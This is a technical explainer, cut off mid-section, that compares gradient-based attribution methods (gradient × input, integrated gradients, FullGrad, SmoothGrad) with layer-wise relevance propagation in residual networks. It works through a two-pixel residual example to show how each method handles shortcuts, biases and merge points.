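# Pixel attribution in residual and branching networks: how layer-wise relevance propagation compares with gradient-based methods

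## What is a non-sequential network, and what must a pixel attribution do in one?

Pixel attribution explains a chosen output of an image classifier, such as the score for the class "cat", by giving each pixel a score for how much it contributed to that output. The scores form an attribution map in the shape of the image, which researchers usually display as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks pixels that raise the output and blue marks pixels that lower it.

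A neural network is sequential if its layers form a single chain, each taking its input from the layer before and passing its output only to the layer after. In a non-sequential network, some of the signal leaves this chain. The network may copy it, add it back at a later layer, stack it beside another signal or multiply it by another signal. Residual networks (ResNets), densely connected networks (DenseNets) and vision transformers are all non-sequential. This matters for attribution because some methods were originally designed for sequential networks. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) point out in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the best-known methods, originally had a rule for passing credit between two consecutive layers. A ResNet also connects layers that are not consecutive.

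### Sensitivity and contribution

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, note that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. But sensitivity (how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly) is worth distinguishing from contribution (how much of the current output comes from that pixel).

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so someone deciding where to put the next dollar would choose the second investment. To find where the final capital came from, we multiply each derivative by the amount invested. If the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and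 the second only $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't fit the total.)

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, make the same distinction between relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs, and gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a perturbation. This distinction is a little too neat. They class gradient × input as a sensitivity method, whereas Ancona and colleagues treat it as a measure of contribution, because multiplying by the input turns a rate into an amount. Gibaru and Nyiri also prove that gradient × input coincides with the simplest LRP rule on some common networks, so the distinction cannot cleanly separate the two families.

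Three methods of estimating contributions recur throughout the literature on residual networks. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. IG averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (a reference input such as a black image) to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, neuron by neuron, until all of it has reached the input.

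### The residual block

The ResNet is the standard example of a non-sequential image classifier. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed it to cure a fault of deep chains: their plain network of 34 layers had a higher error than the one of 18 layers, even on the images used for training. Their remedy was to have each small group of layers learn a correction to its input in place of a whole new output. A block with input x computes

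y = F(x) + x, and then h = ReLU(y),

where F stands for the main branch, a stack of two or three convolutions, and the added x arrives by the shortcut, which carries the input past those layers. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. It acts after the addition, on the sum.

The addition works element by element, so both operands need the same shape. Where the main branch changes the number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer), the block puts a 1×1 convolution on the shortcut and computes y = F(x) + Wₛx. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position of the feature map without using neighbouring positions. He and colleagues call a shortcut with this convolution a projection shortcut, unlike the identity shortcut, which has no parameters.

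ResNet-50, the test case in much of the work on attribution, has 16 such blocks between an initial convolution with max pooling and a final averaging layer with a 1,000-class output. The blocks come in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. In each main branch, the first convolution reduces the number of channels, the second does the spatial processing on this narrower signal and the third widens it again. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, follows every convolution. The first block of each stage increases the number of channels passed between blocks, from 64 to 256 in the first stage and then to 512, 1,024 and 2,048. These 4 blocks therefore have projection shortcuts, and the other 12 have identity shortcuts.

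The 16 blocks are arranged in sequence, but a signal can pass through each one by its main branch or its shortcut. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths from the first block to the last, including one that uses only shortcuts. Some evidence suggests that the shortcuts carry much of the signal. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, He and colleagues measured the spread of the layer outputs and found it generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks of the same depth, and smaller still in deeper ResNets. They took this to mean that a single block in a deep ResNet tends to modify its input only slightly. If so, an attribution method that ignored the shortcuts would trace these small changes but miss much of the signal being changed.

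Other structures break the chain in different ways. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers concatenated rather than summed. Highway networks have gates, which are factors computed from the data that scale the shortcut and can close it. Attention, the central operation of transformers, forms weighted averages of its input with weights that also depend on the input, so it multiplies one signal by another. Some models have two inputs. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents a model that estimates how long a machine will keep working from an image and a time-frequency representation. The model joins the two by concatenation and also has a residual addition.

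### Forks and merge points

An attribution method that works backward through a chain of layers gets each layer's credit from the next layer and passes it to the previous one. In a residual block, a layer's credit can come from more than one layer and may have to be divided among several.

A residual block's input x goes to both the first convolution of the main branch and the addition at the end of the block. Credit returns to this fork along two routes of different length, and the method has to combine the two amounts into one score for x. The addition is the merge point, where the shortcut and the main branch rejoin. There the method has a single amount of credit for each element of the sum and has to divide it between the two operands. Otsuki and colleagues build their whole extension of LRP around this division.

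The chain rule of calculus covers both cases for gradients. LRP needs its own rules, and the original paper already had one for the fork. Even in a sequential network, a single neuron feeds many others, and Bach and colleagues define its relevance as the sum of the messages sent back from all of them. In their seven-neuron example, neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the sum of the messages from those two. The definition doesn't require neurons 5 and 6 to be in the same layer, so it applies to a shortcut without change.

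Some methods average or normalise the returning relevance instead of simply adding it. In the two-input model just described, two streams of relevance return to the concatenation, and the method averages them before splitting the result between the image and the time-frequency data. Because an average is half the sum, this step by itself loses half the relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), earlier work by Nyiri and Gibaru, normalises the two contributions before adding them. Its scores are relative, and adding them directly produced artifacts in the map whenever the shortcut and the main branch returned amounts of different magnitude.

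An attribution method has more freedom at the merge point. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits relevance evenly between the two branches of a residual addition. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which recasts attribution as a game played on the network, shows that the even split is a convention, because one can divide relevance in any proportion ρ to 1 − ρ without changing any forward value. Its own implementation gives the full amount to both operands. Each addition then doubles the total, so after ResNet-50's 16 additions the sum of the scores is 65,536 times too large and no longer meaningful. The normalised map is still the same as under an even split, because every route from output to input crosses every addition exactly once.

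### Completeness and conservation

Whether that sum ought to mean something is the subject of two conditions. Completeness requires the pixel scores to add up to the difference between the output for the image x and the output for the baseline x′:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG satisfies completeness. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, which they report for image models with a black baseline, the scores distribute the output over the pixels. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is desirable because it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.3 then accounts for 0.3 units of the class score, as well as being larger than a score of 0.2. Completeness is also called "summation to delta" and, in cooperative game theory, "efficiency". Nielsen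 and colleagues also list it under "sensitivity", which can be confused with the derivative.

The corresponding condition for LRP is conservation, which requires relevance to sum to the same total at every layer, from the output f(x) down to the pixels. The pixel relevances therefore sum to f(x), with no baseline subtracted. This equals the total required by completeness when f(x′) = 0. Completeness relates only the pixel attributions to the output and places no condition on the layers between them.

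Partway along a main branch of a residual network, the relevance of that branch's neurons alone will not add up to f(x), because part of the relevance is on the shortcut. One has to sum across a complete cut through the network, including the shortcut. A condition on single neurons avoids this difficulty. Bach and colleagues require the relevance arriving at a neuron to equal the relevance it sends on to its inputs, and if this holds at every neuron, relevance is conserved across any such cut. Gibaru and Nyiri state this condition for networks in general, which they treat as directed acyclic graphs (nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop) rather than stacks of layers. They also count the share that goes to biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If biases keep a share, the pixel relevances can sum to less than the output even though no relevance is lost.

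Neither condition is enough to pick out one map, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, the scores 3 and −1 have the right sum, but so do 1.5 and 0.5, which divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The second pair counts the second input as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it. The same choice arises in a residual addition whenever the main branch and the shortcut have opposite signs.

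### A two-pixel example

A network with two pixels and one residual block is small enough to work out by hand and has all the features described so far. For the input x = (2, 1), its forward pass is as follows.

| Step | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x = (x₁, x₂) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden neuron of the main branch | a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 2 |
| Output of the main branch | m = (−0.5a, a) | (−1, 2) |
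| Merge point and ReLU | h = ReLU(x + m) | (1, 3) |
| Network output | f = h₁ + h₂ | 4 |

Each pixel forks into two paths, one through the hidden neuron a and one along the identity shortcut. The paths merge at each of the two elements of h. At h₂ both contributions are positive, with 1 from the shortcut and 2 from the main branch. At h₁ they have opposite signs, with 2 from the shortcut and −1 from the main branch.

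All the ReLUs are active here, meaning each receives a positive number and passes it on unchanged. The shortcut contributes 3 of the output of 4, and the main branch contributes 1. The 3 is easy to assign, with 2 going to the first pixel and 1 to the second. The 1 depends on both pixels through a, and on the bias of −1 inside a. Because of that bias, the main branch contributes nothing until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so below this threshold the block passes its input through unchanged. A black input, x = (0, 0), gives an output of 0, so with a black baseline completeness requires the two pixel scores to add up to 4. Conservation requires the same total, but that total includes any share assigned to the bias.

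## How do gradient × input and integrated gradients carry credit across a shortcut?

Gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) both start from the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The chain rule applies whether the signal splits and rejoins or passes through a single chain of layers, so neither method needs a special rule for shortcuts. The two methods treat biases differently, which determines whether their scores add up to the output.

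### The chain rule at merge points and forks

Let s = u + v be one element of the sum at a merge point, where u arrives by the shortcut and v comes from the main branch. Let g be the derivative of the output f with respect to s. Raising either u or v by a small amount raises s by the same amount, so

∂f/∂u = g and ∂f/∂v = g.

The addition copies the whole gradient to both paths, and the chain rule adds the two gradients where the paths fork. The only extra step for a projection shortcut is passing its gradient back through the 1×1 convolution.

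Backpropagation copies the gradient g at an addition s = u + v to both operands, and this conserves credit because a gradient is a rate, which becomes an amount of credit only when multiplied by a value. The shortcut's credit is u·g and the main branch's is v·g, which sum to (u + v)·g = s·g, the credit that arrived. Relevance is already an amount, so copying it in full to both operands would double the total at every addition. Gradient × input therefore divides credit at a merge point in proportion to the signed values of the operands, as the simplest LRP rule also does.

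In the two-pixel network with x = (2, 1), g is 1 at both elements of the sum, so each path's credit equals its contribution to the output, which is 3 for the shortcut and 1 for the main branch.

Ancona and colleagues write the derivative of an output with respect to an input as a sum over every path from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinearities. The formula applies to shortcuts without modification because a missing connection counts as a weight of zero. It also applies to convolutions and pooling, but not to units that multiply two signals, such as gates.

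### Expanding a stack of blocks into paths

For a whole stack of blocks, the same sum over paths can be written with matrices. Let Jₗ be the Jacobian of the main branch in block l, meaning the matrix of derivatives of the branch's outputs with respect to its inputs. An identity shortcut adds the identity matrix I, so a block without a final ReLU has the Jacobian I + Jₗ. For two blocks, the chain rule gives

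(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

Each of the four terms corresponds to one route through the two blocks: both shortcuts, only the first main branch, only the second main branch, or both main branches. With L blocks, the product has 2ᴸ terms. Backpropagation computes their sum in one pass without listing them.

The original ResNet also has a ReLU after each addition. Its derivative is a mask Dₗ, a diagonal matrix with 1 where the sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. The product for two blocks becomes

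D₂(I + J₂)D₁(I + J₁) = D₂D₁ + D₂D₁J₁ + D₂J₂D₁ + D₂J₂D₁J₁.

Even the shortcut-only route now includes the masks D₂D₁, so a ReLU can block it. This happens in the two-pixel network for the input (1, 3). The hidden neuron is 3 and the main branch outputs (−1.5, 3), so the sum at the merge point is (−0.5, 6) and the ReLU sets the first element to zero. The first pixel then gets no credit through its shortcut, although it still gets some through the hidden neuron and h₂.

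This expansion is exact for the gradient but not for the output. Two blocks with main branches f₁ and f₂ and input y₀ compute y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). The last term doesn't separate into one part for each route, because f₂ is nonlinear. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) expands the output as well, using a Taylor series. The second-order terms apply a linear approximation of the later branch to the output of the earlier one, and the higher-order terms involve higher derivatives.

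Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used this view of paths to study a trained ResNet of 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. Its blocks have no ReLU after the addition, so the simpler product applies. They deleted single main branches and left the shortcuts in place. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on the error, though deleting blocks that reduce the resolution raised it modestly. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG, a sequential network, reduced its performance to chance. Even with 10 blocks deleted, which leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, the ResNet's error stayed around 0.2. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not strongly depend on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Dherin and Munn point out that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters.

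Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient arrives by paths of different lengths, where length is the number of main branches a path passes through. To sample a path of length k, they sent the gradient through the main branches of k randomly chosen blocks and through the shortcuts of all the others. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with k. Over 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 branches, but these carry little gradient. When they multiplied the number of paths of each length by their average gradient, almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of the paths.

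As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which gave it mostly paths of these lengths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

If the result carries over to the gradient of a class score, a gradient-based map of such a network mostly reflects paths through a minority of its blocks. One limitation is that the measurement adds up the sizes of the path gradients, whereas the real gradient is a sum of vectors that can partly cancel.

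### Gradient × input and the missing bias

In the two-pixel network at x = (2, 1), the gradient along the shortcut is (1, 1). On the main branch, the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden neuron a is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0.5) at the pixels. The two gradients add at the fork to give (1.5, 1.5), and multiplying by the pixel values gives the map (3, 1.5). The scores sum to 4.5, but the output is 4.

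| Route | First pixel | Second pixel | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Main branch | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The gap comes from inside the main branch. The hidden neuron's credit is its value times its derivative, 2 × 0.5 = 1. The neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, so its credit divides into 1 for the first pixel, 0.5 for the second and −0.5 for the bias. Gradient × input has no entry for the bias, so it leaves out the −0.5.

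*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap of this kind as the error of a linear approximation. Around (2, 1), the network computes f = 1.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5. For a black image, this formula gives −0.5, but the network outputs 0 because the hidden neuron is off there.

Any ReLU network has such a local formula, f(x) = w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b both depend on which ReLUs are active. The image determines which are active, so b can carry information about the image even though it isn't multiplied by any pixel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a finding that a model using only this bias term still reached over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

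Batch normalisation adds more constants, because at test time it subtracts a running average stored during training, which acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) found in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. ResNet-50 has batch normalisation after every convolution, so there is no reason to expect its gradient × input scores to sum to the class score.

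### Removing the biases or giving them their own scores

The gap disappears in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the image by a positive number α multiplies every activation by α, so f(αx) = αf(x). A residual addition preserves this property, because F(αx) + αx = α(F(x) + x) whenever F has it. Differentiating f(αx) = αf(x) with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ = f(x).

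The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, which therefore satisfy completeness with a black baseline.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that in these networks gradient × input gives each pixel the same score as IG with a zero baseline. The gradient is the same at every point on the line from the black image to the actual one, so averaging it along the line changes nothing. They cover shortcuts by appending an identity matrix to a layer's weights, so that the layer also passes its input on to later layers. A single backward pass then replaces the 20 to 300 that IG usually needs, which matters most when training uses the attributions. They report that removing the biases had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy in the two application domains they tested.

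This remedy is for networks that have not yet been trained. Deleting the bias from the two-pixel network raises its output at (2, 1) from 4 to 4.5, while the gradient × input map stays at (3, 1.5). The map is then complete, but it explains the altered network instead of the original.

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and give them scores of their own. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1. The network is then homogeneous in the pixels and the extra inputs together, so the same argument gives

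f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ.

In the two-pixel network, the second sum is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which closes the gap. The derivative with respect to a bias inside a main branch already includes every later shortcut and branch between that bias and the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that full gradients sum to f(x), whereas IG sums to f(x) − f(x′). If the two-pixel network had an extra bias of 1 at its output, full gradients would sum to 5, but IG with a black baseline would still sum to 4.

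The bias scores still aren't assigned to pixels. In a convolutional network, each convolution adds its bias at every position, so the bias scores of each channel form a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method takes absolute values, rescales each map to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds all the maps to the one from gradient × input. Because of the absolute values and rescaling, the final map no longer sums to the output. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no spatial layout. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a variant, FullGrad+, that also adds a gradient × input map for every layer.

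In Srinivas and Fleuret's tests on VGG networks, FullGrad identified important and unimportant pixels better than the methods they compared it with. VGG networks are sequential, so these tests are not evidence about shortcuts. FullGrad did poorly on a task that required telling positive from negative evidence in handwritten digits until Srinivas and Fleuret removed the absolute values and rescaling.

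### Integrated gradients

IG accounts for biases without giving them scores. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of pixel i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is

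φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0) = f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues require f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for the kinks in ReLUs.

The proof treats f as a function from images to scores, so it holds for any arrangement of shortcuts and branches that computes f. Integrated gradients' attributions also depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* states this property as an axiom called implementation invariance. Gradient × input also satisfies it.

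For the two-pixel network with a black baseline, the line consists of the points (2α, α). The hidden neuron computes ReLU(3α − 1), so it is off until α = 1/3. The gradient is (1, 1) on the first third of the line, where only the shortcut responds to the pixels, and (1.5, 1.5) on the rest. The average for each pixel is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 4/3.

Multiplying by the pixel values gives (8/3, 4/3), which sums to 4. The shortcut contributes (2, 1) of this, as it did under gradient × input, and the main branch contributes (2/3, 1/3). The main branch's share now sums to 1, its actual contribution. In effect, IG has divided the bias of −0.5 between the pixels, assigning −1/3 to the first and −1/6 to the second.

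The methods differ more when the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives the input no credit. On the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so IG gives the input 2 × 0.5 = 1. Full gradients assign the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU and nothing to the input.

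Completeness doesn't determine how credit is divided between the pixels. Another route from black to (2, 1) raises the first pixel to its full value and then the second. Adding up the changes in the output along this route gives (2.5, 1.5). Raising the second pixel first gives (3, 1). Both maps sum to 4, and averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory, gives (2.75, 1.25). Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

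Srinivas and Fleuret object that IG scores can conflict with the network's behavior near the image. They construct a function that is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is more sensitive to the first input, yet IG from zero gives (2.5, 3.5), a higher score for the second. They also prove that no map with one score per pixel can, in general, be complete and depend only on the local linear formula. For n pixels, that formula has n weights and a constant, but the map has only n scores. The objection matters if the map is meant to show sensitivity. The second input's larger score is still reasonable as a measure of contribution from the baseline onward, because that input added more to the output over the early part of the line.

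### Choosing a baseline and the number of steps

An IG score is always relative to the baseline. If the baseline for the two-pixel network is (1, 1), where the output is 2.5, the map for (2, 1) is (1.5, 0). The second pixel scores zero because it has the same value in both images. For the same reason, black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, even where a dark region identifies the object.

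Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero and which contains no signal. An output near zero is not enough by itself, because an image of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" after imperceptible changes. If that image is the baseline for an elephant, the map may show traces of the microscope. Black images and random noise both contain no signal, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may give cleaner maps of edges. Another option is to average the scores over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores sum to the output minus the mean output of the baselines.

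In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line, computing one gradient per point. If the points are at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, the scores for the two-pixel network with a black baseline have the following sums.

| Steps | Sum of the scores | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.005 | 0.005 |

With one step, the only point is the image itself, so the result is gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ too much. This check can miss errors in individual pixels that cancel in the sum. It also can't detect a poor baseline, since the map (1.5, 0) passes it exactly.

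### Why the maps of residual networks stay noisy

A complete map can still be hard to read. For Inception V3, a network with parallel branches, Ancona and colleagues compared several gradient-based maps with maps made by covering patches of the image. The gradient-based scores varied much more from one pixel to the next.

One likely cause is that gradients in deep ReLU networks change abruptly with the input. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient of small untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually. With 24 layers and no shortcuts, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The gradient of a 50-layer network with shortcuts fell between the two.

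They explain this by counting paths. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two different inputs. Without shortcuts, each layer halves the proportion of active paths that the two inputs share, so the correlation between their gradients after L layers is (1/2)ᴸ. With a shortcut around each layer, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2, with one part from the shortcut and one from the main branch. It multiplies the covariance of the two gradients by 1 + 1/2, because the shortcut passes both gradients on unchanged. The correlation is therefore (3/4)ᴸ, which is larger but still decays exponentially.

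Batch normalisation slows the decay much more. The signal's variance grows from block to block, and batch normalisation scales the signal down before each main branch, so later branches make up a smaller proportion of the total. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β multiplies the main branch.

| Network with 100 layers | Correlation between gradients |
|---|---|
| No shortcuts | indistinguishable from 0 |
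| Shortcuts, no batch normalisation | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Shortcuts, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.1 |
| Shortcuts, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.7 |

Ordinary ResNets add the main branch at full strength (β = 1). Their shortcuts preserve some common structure in the gradients, but a correlation of 0.1 means that most of the gradient still differs between inputs. If similar differences arise between almost identical images, much of a ResNet's gradient map reflects the exact pattern of active ReLUs rather than the content of the image.

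The theory supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. It applies to fully connected networks before training, although Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They expect shattering to decrease during training and leave its effect at that stage as an open problem. The theory also considers correlations between two typical inputs, not between an image and a slightly altered copy.

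SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each copy and takes the mean:

(1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where M is the original map and each εₖ is Gaussian noise.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual standard deviation of the noise as 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. Averaging the copies' gradients preserves their common part and shrinks the parts peculiar to each copy. If those parts are independent, averaging over 50 copies reduces them to about a seventh of their size, since √50 ≈ 7.

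In the two-pixel network, the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) where x₁ + x₂ passes 1, so slightly darkening an image just above this threshold can change its gradient abruptly. SmoothGrad makes this change gradual by averaging the gradients of noisy copies of the image. If half the copies fall on each side of the threshold, the average is (1.25, 1.25). The resulting map describes a neighbourhood of the image rather than the image alone. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, and that these copies add noise to the map.

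SmoothGrad changes only the input, so it works on residual networks without alteration and can be combined with other gradient-based methods. *SmoothGrad* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports more coherent maps when it is used with IG. Each noisy copy's IG scores sum to that copy's output minus the baseline's, so the averaged scores sum to the mean output over the noisy copies minus f(x′), which differs slightly from IG's usual total of f(x) − f(x′).

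## How does LRP divide relevance where a shortcut rejoins the main branch?

Unlike gradient-based methods, LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the shortcut and the main branch where they merge. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which can produce different pixel rankings for the same image.

### The redistribution formula and its variants

The rule that Bach and colleagues introduced works one neuron at a time. Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, and let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of its input i. Each input gets a share of Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution, and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds:

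Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

For each neuron j, the fractions sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. Propagation starts at the output, where the chosen class has relevance equal to its score and every other class has zero.

The variants of LRP differ in what counts as a contribution. In a layer with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and biases bⱼ, neuron j receives the total zⱼ = Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ. The symbol w⁺ means w where w is positive and 0 otherwise.

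| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that goes to input i |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| LRP-ε | xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) |
| LRP-γ | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) |
| z⁺ rule | xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺ |

LRP-0 uses signed contributions as they are. LRP-ε adds a small term to the denominator to keep it away from zero. LRP-γ gives positive weights extra influence, and the z⁺ rule ignores negative weights. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon et al., 2020), a review by several of LRP's developers, combines LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ in a single formula with two parameters, γ and ε. Setting both to zero gives LRP-0, and letting γ grow without limit gives the z⁺ rule.

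LRP rules differ in whether the bias receives relevance. Samek and colleagues define LRP-γ so that the sum in the denominator includes the bias, as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1. The bias then receives a share of the relevance, and the shares of the real inputs no longer sum to the whole. Samek and colleagues therefore state conservation only for layers without biases. Otsuki and colleagues use the z⁺ rule and leave the bias out of the denominator, so all the relevance goes to the inputs.

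The rules give different results for the hidden neuron of the two-pixel network, which computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At x = (2, 1), the first pixel contributes 2, the second 1 and the bias −1. If the neuron has relevance 1, the rules divide that relevance as follows.

| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel | Bias | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
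| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| z⁺ rule | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Setting ε = 2 exaggerates the effect. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) uses ε = 0.01 when training networks to ignore image backgrounds by penalising the relevance LRP assigns to the background. With ε that small, the absorbed share is negligible unless the neuron's total input is also small, which happens when contributions are weak or cancel each other. LRP-ε therefore removes relevance mainly from neurons where LRP-0 would divide it unreliably.

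Programs often combine the rules. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-γ for the convolutions near the input and LRP-0 or LRP-ε for other layers. For the pixels themselves they use the zᴮ rule, which knows the lowest possible pixel value l and the highest possible value h. It counts the contribution of pixel i as

(xᵢ − lᵢ)·wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)·wᵢⱼ⁻,

where w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. Both terms are never negative, since a pixel can't be below l or above h. Unlike under gradient × input, a black pixel can get relevance under this rule, because being dark counts as a contribution wherever the weight is negative.

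### Why a fork needs no new rule and a merge point does

At a fork, the outer sum in the redistribution formula adds the relevance returning from the shortcut and the main branch. Both amounts are known by the time the backward pass reaches the fork, and adding them is the only way to conserve relevance. Bassi and colleagues use the same sum for the input of every residual block.

At a merge point the number of unknowns is larger. Let u be the value that arrives by the shortcut, v the value from the main branch and R the relevance of their sum. The method has to find two amounts, Rᵤ and Rᵥ, and conservation supplies one equation:

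Rᵤ + Rᵥ = R.

Any choice of Rᵤ satisfies this if Rᵥ is the remainder. The choice is also separate for each element of the sum. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, each addition in the first stage of ResNet-50 has 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816 elements, and each element can have a different ratio.

In the two-pixel network, LRP has to divide a relevance of 1 at h₁, where the shortcut contributes 2 and the main branch contributes −1. At h₂, it has to divide a relevance of 3, where the shortcut contributes 1 and the main branch contributes 2.

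### Treating the addition as a linear layer

An addition is a linear layer with two inputs, both with weight 1 and without a bias. Applying LRP-0 to it gives the signed proportional split:

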